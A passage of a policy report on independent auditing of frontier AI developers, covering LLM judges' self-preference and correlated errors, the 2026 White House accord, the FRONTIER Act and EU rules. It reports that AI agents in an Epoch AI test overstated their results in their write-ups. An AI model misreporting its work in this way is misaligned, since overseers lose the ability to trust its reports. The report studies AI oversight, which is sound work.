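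Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), however, think in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that much of this apparent favouritism arises because a model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it. They reran four earlier studies and compared how often a model preferred its own wrong answer with how often it preferred another model's wrong answer. Only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. On one reading test, Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, but only 6.5 percentage points of that was extra preference for its own work.

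The bias sometimes persisted. In a test of general helpfulness, the smallest Qwen 2.5 models showed none, but one with 32 billion parameters showed a bias of 11.9 points. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) covers ten newer judges and casts more doubt on self-preference. GPT-5.5 at first seemed to favour its own work and Grok 4.3 to mark its own down, but the apparent self-preference disappeared under controls.

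The sceptics' explanation is hardly more reassuring for an auditor. If a judge can't recognise a bad answer because it would have made the same mistake, it is unreliable exactly where the audit matters, whether or not it favours itself.

### Would a different model help?

Using another company's model as the judge should remove most direct self-preference, but different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*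 (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

Kim and colleagues also had models mark other models' answers, using their own answers as the key. The judges overrated weaker models, because they accepted mistakes they shared, and underrated stronger ones, because they marked down correct answers that differed from their own. An auditor using an older model to judge a new one could therefore underestimate a dangerous ability.

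Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were about as informative as two independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

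*SynthAVE* (2026), a later study on labelling products for online shops, similarly found that its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. The panel still beat every individual judge, whereas Kohli's was no better than its best member. Using a different type of AI may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built specifically to make decisions.

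With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, about 4.5% of the 1,000 defects in the example would get through, which is closer to the 6% case than to the 1% case. The figure is only illustrative, because the correlation comes from judging sentences, which is very different from auditing a frontier model.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors, using 15 open-weight models. When they read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activity. When they used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models judged true were false. An auditor should therefore consider a judge model's accuracy as well as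 which company made it.

Some shared mistakes are easy to catch, even without knowing the right answer. If two judges both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, both must be wrong about one of the claims. But checking for contradictions won't catch a judge that consistently gives the wrong answer.

### Who checks the AI's report?

An auditor might also use AI agents to run experiments and write up the results, but a test by Epoch AI suggests caution. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had published and the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups overstated their results, which Epoch AI could tell because it had the experiments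 to compare with the claims. An auditor would need to keep its own logs to make the same comparison.

Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read. This could open up records that a developer would otherwise withhold, but it would be risky if the developer's own model wrote the summary, because the auditor could not directly check what it left out. Letting one auditor read a random selection of the originals on the company's premises would be safer.

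Auditors can also lose their tools at short notice. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June, an auditor relying on it would have had to wait until 1 July or rebuild its tests around another model. An open-weight model running on the auditor's own computers avoids this risk, but if it is weaker than the model under test, it may miss or misjudge what that model can do.

The most direct safeguard is for people to check some of the AI judge's verdicts, as a second team repeated some of the auditors' readings in the Gujarat experiment. If 1% of the judge's clearances are wrong, a person who reads 300 cleared transcripts at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance falls to about 26%. Random checks can expose a judge that makes frequent mistakes, but they are likely to miss a rare, serious failure. To find one, the auditor has to plant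 known examples or search where it expects the judge to be weak.

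## Can voluntary commitments secure the separation?

An auditor can plant test cases or read original records only if a developer gives it access. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, promising to bring in outside auditors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The White House now lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, in xAI's place. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had made similar promises to the Biden administration in 2023.

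The accord has no legal force. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* conveys its status fairly well.

### Four promises

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the signed text, which commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and after release, and makes sure they don't break into other people's systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" checks it again, and an independent board committee receives everyone's reports.

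The outside auditor assesses only whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company defines what is intended. If a developer designs a filter to stop 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and it does, the auditor can truthfully report that the control works. The accord leaves the developer to decide whether the 10% that get through make the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI made this kind of decision itself when it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient.

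The accord had no deadlines at first. The White House task force responsible for it adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Promise | First deadline | Left to the company |
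|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What the standards require |
| Internal team | In place by 31 December 2026 | Its size, and whether it can stop a release |
| External auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see and when it must finish |
| Independent board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | What happens to a model after a bad finding |

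The companies have to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor that signs in December may not yet know what standards it will audit against. Each company also writes its own standards, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. The wording for the board committee is even softer, with the companies saying they "will aim" to have it meet, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

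The accord uses the word "independent" without defining it. Desai points out that it has no rules on who may carry out the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore choose its auditor, pay it, buy consulting from it and replace it after an unwelcome report. Meta could hire EY, which already audits its finances. The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, used to run the SEC, so he would know how financial regulators deal with such conflicts.

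The White House named no auditors when it announced the deadlines. Anthropic could probably count its existing arrangement with either Accenture or METR towards its promise, since the accord accepts evaluators as well as auditors.

If an auditor finds something seriously wrong, the board committee is supposed to see that the company deals with it, but the four promises don't require the company to delay a release, tell a regulator or publish the finding. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, so a signatory that announced an audit and never commissioned one might face a case. But it is hard to catch a company breaking standards that it wrote and can rewrite.

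### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the Biden administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Among other things, they promised to test new models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, partly with outside experts. The reporters O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that the commitments did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

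Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani later scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average score there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

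These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. A developer with excellent security could keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. Some of the 16 companies, such as Adobe, were also far from building the most powerful models, so promises written for companies that did build them were a poor fit. Still, after two years outsiders could not tell whether most of the companies had kept one of their more important promises, because nobody had agreed on what counted as proof.

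The record on outside testing is better. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute that became CAISI access to major models before and after their release, and the British institute, UK AISI, has tested many models by invitation. These arrangements were voluntary and gave the testers little control. OpenAI released Astra even though UK AISI had not been able to finish its tests.

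The 2026 accord covers more of what happens inside a company than the 2023 commitments did, including training, and it also involves the board and sets deadlines. It is less demanding in one respect, because the 2023 companies promised testing before release, while the 2026 accord does not tie the outside audit to any release.

### Why a developer might refuse alone

A developer may sincerely want strict audits for the whole industry and still avoid them itself. Strict audits sometimes delay a profitable model, and a rival that skips them can win customers in the meantime. The table shows invented payoffs for two developers, with A's payoff first.

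| | B accepts strict audits | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts strict audits | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| A refuses | 12, 4 | 7, 7 |

If B accepts strict audits, A gets 12 by refusing them and 10 by accepting. If B refuses, A gets 7 by refusing and 4 by accepting. A does better by refusing in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore refuse and get 7, although each would get 10 if both accepted, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

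Promising to accept doesn't change any of these payoffs, but a reward for accepting would. Suppose customers, insurers, investors and government buyers together made a strict audit worth an extra 2.5 to any developer that had one. If B accepted, A would get 12.5 by accepting too and 12 by refusing. If B refused, A would get 6.5 by accepting and 7 by refusing. Each developer would therefore want to accept as long as it expected the other to.

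An accord can make a difference in this situation, because a public promise gives each company a reason to expect the other to go along. In the example, this situation arises when the reward is between 2 and 3. With a smaller reward, the companies would sign and then back out. With a larger one, each would accept strict audits even if the other refused, so they would not need an accord.

The reward has to go only to strict audits. If a lenient audit costs the developer nothing and customers can't tell it from a strict one, it earns the developer the same 2.5. A developer facing a strictly audited rival would then get 14.5 with a lenient audit and 12.5 with a strict one. This is why the accord's missing definitions matter so much. Until outsiders can tell strict auditors from lenient ones, greater demand for audits will mostly increase demand for lenient audits.

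Companies could also keep their promises without any outside reward if they face the same choice with every generation of models. A developer that drops out gains 2 once, then loses 3 in every later round if its rival responds by dropping out too. Keeping the promise is the better choice if the chance of another round is always at least 40%. If the rival needs two rounds to notice, that chance must be at least about 63%. Publishing audits promptly makes cheating easier to notice, and so makes the agreement easier to sustain.

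The AI industry may be a bad place to rely on this. A developer that thinks its next model will give it a lasting lead has little reason to care about later rounds. There are also more than two players, and Chinese developers, Microsoft and Amazon never promised anything under the accord. On the other hand, the Free Press Journal reported that the accord followed suggestions from technology leaders to slow frontier development. A company in the position of A or B might well ask for this, since it wants a restraint that would put it at a disadvantage if it adopted it alone.

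### Who might reward a strict audit?

Business customers already make software companies pay for audits that no law requires. Many refuse to buy an online service without a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines how the seller protects data. Desai describes a new offering from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It adds technical tests of AI agents to a SOC 2 examination and repeats the tests every quarter, which is sensible because AI systems change quickly. But buyers mainly care about their own data, and the seller still chooses and pays the auditor.

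Government procurement can set firmer rules without forcing them on everyone. A cloud company that wants to sell to US federal agencies generally needs an assessment by an accredited outside firm under the FedRAMP programme. Companies that don't want federal contracts can ignore this requirement, but the contracts are valuable enough that many comply. The government could now require similar assessments for AI models. This would only secure strict safeguards if the government wanted them as a buyer, and in its dispute with Anthropic the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions.

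An investor who owns shares only in A would want A to refuse audits while B accepts. An investor with equal stakes in both developers would want both to accept, because the combined payoff is 20 if both accept, 16 if only one does and 14 if neither does. Large funds and cloud companies with money in several AI developers therefore have a financial reason to press for audits across the industry. They might also push all the developers to move faster if the whole sector were booming, since the payoffs in the table don't include harm to outsiders.

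Insurers could charge less for a developer with a strict auditor, but few now offer enough cover for the discount to matter to a frontier company. If insurance isn't compulsory, a developer can also buy less of it.

### Underwriters Laboratories

The best precedent for a voluntary scheme began with fire insurers. In 1893 William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, was inspecting wiring for insurers at the Chicago World's Fair. Electricity was new, and insurers were paying for fires without knowing which equipment caused them. Merrill persuaded them to back a small laboratory. They were its first clients, and they lost money if it passed dangerous equipment. The laboratory ran its first test in 1894 and became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901.

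Manufacturers' fees gradually replaced the insurers' money. Manufacturers paid because the mark helped them sell to anyone who worried about fire, including shops, builders and insurers, and because one test saved them from satisfying each of these separately. UL's inspectors also visit factories unannounced to check that the products on the line match the one it tested.

UL now has the same conflict of interest as any auditor paid by its clients. Its testing business, UL Solutions, has been listed on the New York Stock Exchange since 2024, and a manufacturer can take its product to a competing laboratory. But UL has tens of thousands of clients and could lose almost any one of them without much damage. Losing a client would do more damage to an AI auditor that had five frontier developers as clients.

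The model can work quickly, as it did with hoverboards. In late 2015, boards with faulty batteries began catching fire in people's homes. Amazon stopped selling many hoverboards in December, and UL had a certification for their electrical systems by February 2016. A legislature could not easily have acted that fast. The US consumer product regulator then warned the industry that it would treat boards that didn't meet the new requirements as dangerous, and in July companies recalled about half a million boards.

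The regulator's warning points to a weakness in UL as an example of voluntary certification. Many local electrical codes call for equipment that a recognised laboratory has approved, and federal workplace rules do the same for much of the equipment that employees use. The federal government decides which laboratories qualify and can withdraw its recognition. A manufacturer can ignore UL in theory, but it would often have trouble selling or installing its product without a mark from UL or a competitor. Market pressure and law have supported each other for so long that UL's success can't show what market pressure would have achieved alone.

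Manufacturers have also fooled UL. Federal Pacific Electric obtained UL approvals by deception and sold circuit breakers for American homes under the UL mark. The deception came to light in 1980, after the company's new owner disclosed it. UL was fooled even though circuit breakers are much simpler than AI models and it could take one apart.

### Buyers and bystanders

A kettle mostly endangers the people who buy it. Suppose strict testing costs 10 million and prevents 40 million of harm. If 36 million of that harm would fall on the buyers, they gain by paying a little more for a tested kettle. If only 4 million would fall on them, they would rather have the cheaper, untested one, even though testing prevents harm worth four times its cost.

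A faulty kettle can start a fire that spreads to neighbours, who had no say in buying it. The insurers who founded UL had a reason to care about those neighbours because they often insured them too. Cyber insurers are in a somewhat similar position with AI. If a model helps criminals attack a thousand businesses, the insurers of those businesses pay, whoever sold the model. They could fund tests together and publish the results, as car insurers do. But they would find it harder to know which model had contributed to an attack, and without that they could not tell which developer's weak safeguards had cost them money.

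The kettle comparison holds for some AI products, such as a tool for drafting contracts, because the law firm that buys it will suffer if the tool invents a clause.

In the Hugging Face, Medicare and Philadelphia police incidents, however, the developer was running the model itself, so there was no buyer who could have insisted on an audit.

Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the chemical industry, had mixed results that fit this distinction. American chemical companies started it in 1988, four years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. For many years members did not have to let outsiders verify that they followed its rules. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in one 2013 study that the programme cut accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. In another study that year, they found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution,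 weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme.

An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its own workers, whereas most of the cost of pollution falls on people living nearby. This is only one possible explanation, and the companies were not randomly assigned to the programme. But if it is right, the accord may do more to protect developers from failures that hurt them, such as theft of their models, than to protect other people.

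### What the auditors want

Some of the loudest calls for stricter rules come from firms that the rules would apply to. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an article associated with Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, which audits technology companies, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors. A credible market would protect the public, and it would also benefit careful auditors commercially by preventing careless ones from undercutting them. The worry about undercutting fits the studies of vehicle inspection.

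Desai wants the signatories themselves to agree on minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work. Like Langenbucher, she worries that customers will read too much into a narrow report, so she wants auditors to state the limits of each one.

Desai's firm, Schellman, would benefit if developers had to buy assurance from accredited firms. Strict entry requirements could shut out small research groups that know how to find a dangerous ability in a model but have never audited controls. Desai partly recognises this risk, since she thinks the work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background qualifies someone for all of it. She also wants standards that smaller developers can afford. A good test of any proposed qualification would be whether a research group such as METR could meet it without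 becoming an assurance firm.

EY's *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) encourages boards to oversee AI more actively. EY also sells assurance, and a more active board is likely to buy more of it. This interest doesn't make the firms wrong. They are asking for limits on their own conduct as well as a larger market, and a developer looking for an easy audit would want to leave out the limits.

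### Is a promise faster than a law?

Defenders of the accord think cooperation can achieve more than regulation, at least for now. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

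One advantage of voluntary commitments is speed. If the companies keep to their dates, all six will have auditors about three months after signing. The FRONTIER Act, introduced two months before the accord, was still a bill in December. Congress can legislate quickly after a disaster, as it did when it passed Sarbanes-Oxley less than eight months after Enron filed for bankruptcy. But that law did not require large companies to get an auditor's opinion on their internal controls until late 2004.

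Nobody yet knows how best to audit a frontier developer. Six companies trying different auditors could learn more than one agency that fixes a method in advance, and they can change a bad method without waiting for Congress. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, so a year of voluntary audits could serve as a trial. Outsiders would need to see the results, because legislators would learn very little from private reports to six board committees.

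Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, gives a less generous reading, in which the companies got permission to press ahead and police themselves. Critics can also point out that a voluntary commitment may replace a law rather than lead to one. The companies that made commitments in 2023 intended to keep them until regulation covered much the same issues. More than three years later, no federal law requires them to have an outside audit.

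By the 31 December deadline, the public will learn only whether the companies have hired auditors. The companies could disclose more at almost no cost by publishing each auditor's name, fee, scope of work and other business with the company, and the date on which its conclusion will appear. If one of the six did this and its customers rewarded it, the others would have a reason to do the same.

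## What would a law have to require?

A law could settle questions that the White House accord leaves to each company, such as who may act as the auditor and what happens after a bad report. The most detailed American attempt at such a law is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties and shows no progress since the bill was referred to two House committees.

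### Private regulators under licence

The bill relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs), an idea that grew out of a proposal for "regulatory markets". Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, published a first version in 2019, and King cites their fuller version of April 2023. In a regulatory market, the government sets a target outcome, such as a maximum number of serious accidents a year, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which compete on method and price. The government withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the target.

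The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls "private governance", which he likens to bank supervision. According to Weil, Fathom then turned it into model legislation. In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, companies join voluntarily, and those that pass earn a "gold standard" seal of approval. The FRONTIER Act would require verification for the largest developers.

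Regulatory markets work best when the government can measure results, for example by counting accidents among each verifier's clients. Waiting for several AI catastrophes to find out which verifier was careless would be too dangerous, so officials would have to judge the verifiers' work before anything went wrong.

The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, so it too sets no numerical target. Suppose two models each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million a year. One brings benefits worth $50 million a year and the other $10 billion a year. With identical safeguards, the first would fail and the second would pass. On a literal reading, the second would pass even if its developer refused to spend $1 million on a precaution that would halve the risk and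 so prevent an average of $50 million of damage a year. The result also depends on an estimate of the benefits, which the developer has a strong incentive to inflate.

### Which developers are covered?

The bill divides developers into three tiers. Each higher tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
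| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; have a yearly compliance audit; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Retain a licensed IVO for continuous assessment |

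To count as "very large", a company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test. King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything. With no revenue, it would not even count as "large", so it would need neither a compliance auditor nor an IVO. This gap is serious because such a company would run its models internally, where no customer could notice a problem. King suggests that meeting either test should be enough.

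The computing threshold could also be a problem, because the Commerce Department could raise it but not lower it. If researchers learned to build equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, some dangerous models might fall outside the law. King would let officials move the threshold in either direction and would extend the law to any model that scored high enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

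### Following the rules and having good rules

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives provides for two kinds of audit. One is a yearly compliance audit, in which a third party would check whether a large developer has followed its own framework. This resembles the audit in the White House accord, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the framework, so the developer would have less freedom to write a weak one.

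An IVO would judge whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards were good enough. If the bill had been in force in September, an IVO could have made its own judgment of Astra's safeguards, but OpenAI would not have had to wait for it before releasing the model.

The bill sets stricter conflict-of-interest rules for the compliance auditor than for the IVO. Neither the developer nor the compliance auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must disclose any conflicts of interest among the staff. But the bill does not define "financial interest". Owning shares would clearly count, but using a developer's products heavily might not, so Accenture could perhaps audit Anthropic.

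Section 3(c) sets out the rules for IVOs but leaves most of the details to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary must require IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, disclose their funding and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The section does not itself ban shared ownership, consulting for the developer or fees that depend on the result. The Under Secretary could ban all three in regulations, which are due within 180 days of enactment, and the rules might then be stricter than those for compliance auditors. A less determined official could require little more than a disclosure form.

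An IVO would have much stronger rights of access than invited evaluators have today. A developer would have to give its IVO unredacted records and access to its staff and systems, including systems it uses only internally. The developer could impose reasonable security measures, but the IVO would have to describe any significant limits on its work in its report. A developer that refused access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

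### What happens after a bad report

Suppose that on 1 March an IVO reports that a developer's safeguards against cyberattacks are inadequate. The bill sets the following deadlines.

| Date | Next step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time |
| By 15 March | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or plans to do |
| By 22 March | The IVO sends the developer a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
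| By 31 March | The developer sends the Commerce Department its response and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report |

An IVO has to submit a report at least every six months. If new evidence overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to submit another. Both sides receive the report at the same time, so the developer can't suppress it, although it could still argue with the IVO about a draft.

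The public might not learn how the dispute ended. The developer has to publish the report of 1 March but not the IVO's opinion of 22 March, and under the bill, the material that the Commerce Department receives is exempt from freedom of information requests.

The timetable also sets no deadline for the developer to repair its safeguards. The bill fines a developer for not responding, but not for failing to follow the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary's regulations may require corrective action in some circumstances, though it is unclear how the government would enforce this. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close such gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

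Ignoring the report would still be risky for the developer. Victims of a later attack could use the report in court, because the bill leaves the developer's ordinary liability in place. The developer therefore has good reason to repair the safeguards, but also to choose an IVO that is unlikely to write such a report.

If the IVO decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional suspension order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. Anyone who disobeyed an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day and, if they did so wilfully, up to ten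 years in prison.

Much therefore depends on the word "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". Since the bill also defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one, almost any such risk that already exists might count as "present". But a court might well require something more urgent. In that case, a serious but slow-moving problem would lead to letters and a published report, but no order.

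The bill would also limit the government by making the emergency procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June the administration placed two Anthropic models under export controls on the day it learned of a bypass. If it acted on similar grounds under this bill, it would have to explain its reasons and offer a hearing, which would be valuable protection for the developer.

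The Medicare breach shows a gap in the bill's rules on incidents, which would not have required OpenAI to tell the Australian agency. Under the bill, a developer would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident, which includes losing control of a frontier model. If the breach counted as one, OpenAI would have had to report it to the department by about 15 August. OpenAI told the agency on 10 September.

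### How much separation does the bill secure?

The table applies the four dimensions of structural independence to both auditors.

| | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No financial interests in either direction | Must be independent of the AI industry; regulations settle the details |
| Income | The developer chooses and pays, but the fee can't depend on the result | The developer chooses and pays; regulations may limit the fee |
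| Governance | Reports to the developer, which publishes a redacted version | Reports to the government and the developer at once; no rules on the IVO's board |
| Legal exposure | Ordinary lawsuits | Loss of licence, but immunity from most lawsuits after a catastrophe |

The developer keeps its most useful source of influence, the power to choose another IVO. King writes that the developer would retain an IVO "of its choice", and the bill sets no minimum contract, no limit on dismissals and no rotation. A developer that disliked the report of 1 March could hire someone else in April. It could not suppress the report, which the government would already have, but every other IVO would see that a competitor had been replaced after delivering it.

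The bill has a possible equivalent of Gujarat's repeat measurements. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. The bill permits, but doesn't require, the Under Secretary to order these assessments at random and give them to a different IVO, which would make leniency much riskier.

The Under Secretary could probably use the conflict rules to ban consulting and require long contracts. Assigning IVOs to developers would be harder. The bill requires each developer to "retain" one, so a developer that objected to its assigned IVO would have a plausible case in court. Congress could avoid that dispute by adding a sentence that lets the Under Secretary make assignments. It would also need to add a provision for a levy to pay the IVOs, since the bill allows the department to charge developers fees only for registration.

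### Europe still relies mainly on self-assessment

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. It provides for licensed private assessors, but it lets developers assess many of these systems themselves.

| AI system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and education | The developer |
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The developer, if it fully applies official EU standards; otherwise a notified body |
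| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |
| The most capable general-purpose models | The developer, supervised by the European Commission |

EU lawmakers explained in the Act's preamble that they restricted outside assessment at first because professional certifiers still had limited experience with AI. That was a reasonable worry, but certifiers won't gain much experience if nobody has to hire them.

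An amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). There will therefore be little evidence before 2028 of how well notified bodies judge AI under the Act.

When a biometric system needs a notified body, the developer can choose any qualified one, unless the system is meant for the police, immigration or asylum authorities. In that case, a public authority acts as the notified body. So the EU has already removed the developer's choice of assessor in one especially sensitive area, at least when the developer can't assess the system itself.

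No notified body checks general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra. Their developers can instead show that they are meeting their legal duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, developers of the most capable models test them and also have independent outsiders evaluate them. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or if they look early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is practical while evaluators are scarce, but a developer might also fail to find one because it offered poor terms.

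The Commission has a stronger power to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for example when a company's own documents are not enough to show whether it is obeying the law. The company can also face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Because the company doesn't choose the experts, this arrangement keeps evaluators more independent of the company than the FRONTIER Act does, but it covers occasional investigations rather than continuous audits.

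### State laws without auditors

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an audit. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, explain how they use outside evaluators, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect in January 2027. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

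A Fathom author argues in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois leave developers "grading their own homework". This is broadly right for California and New York. Their laws make it easier to catch a company breaking its own promises, which matters, but they don't give anyone outside the company the job of checking. Langenbucher surveyed AI laws in the EU and American states and found that compulsory audits are rare.

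### What happened in New York City

One of the exceptions is New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, which covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias by race and sex within the past year. The employer also has to publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

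Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues tested the law in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or less than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers may not all have broken the law. Some may not have used a hiring algorithm. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A company could conclude that its recruiters made the real decisions and skip the audit. Outsiders could not tell whether a company had done this or had ignored the law, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

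In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the law. The department had relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in two years. It had also looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Job applicants seldom know that an algorithm rejected them, so they were unlikely to complain. The fines were also small, starting at $500 for a first violation. An employer that did get an audit could keep using a tool that performed badly, because the law sets no passing score.

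The FRONTIER Act avoids some of these mistakes. Spending and revenue are easier to verify than how much a recruiter relied on an algorithm, large developers must register with the government, and the fines are far higher. But New York's department barely used its legal powers, and an understaffed federal office could do the same.

A serious worry about the bill is that it does little to set up the office that would carry it out. According to *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, the only basis for the Under Secretary's office is one line in the definitions. The bill gives the office no budget and no special authority to hire experts at higher pay. An earlier draft gave many of these duties to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and authorised $100 million a year for three years. Congress could still add the money later, but without it the office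 would have to write three sets of regulations in 180 days while recruiting the people to write them.

### What the companies want

In June 2026 Anthropic argued in its *Advanced AI Framework* that developers' self-assessments are not enough. It wanted outside evaluation to be compulsory, and the government to be able to block or deter a model's release if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. A commentator quoted in Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* thinks compulsory audits would also help insurers offer clearer cover, because someone independent would have checked the risk.

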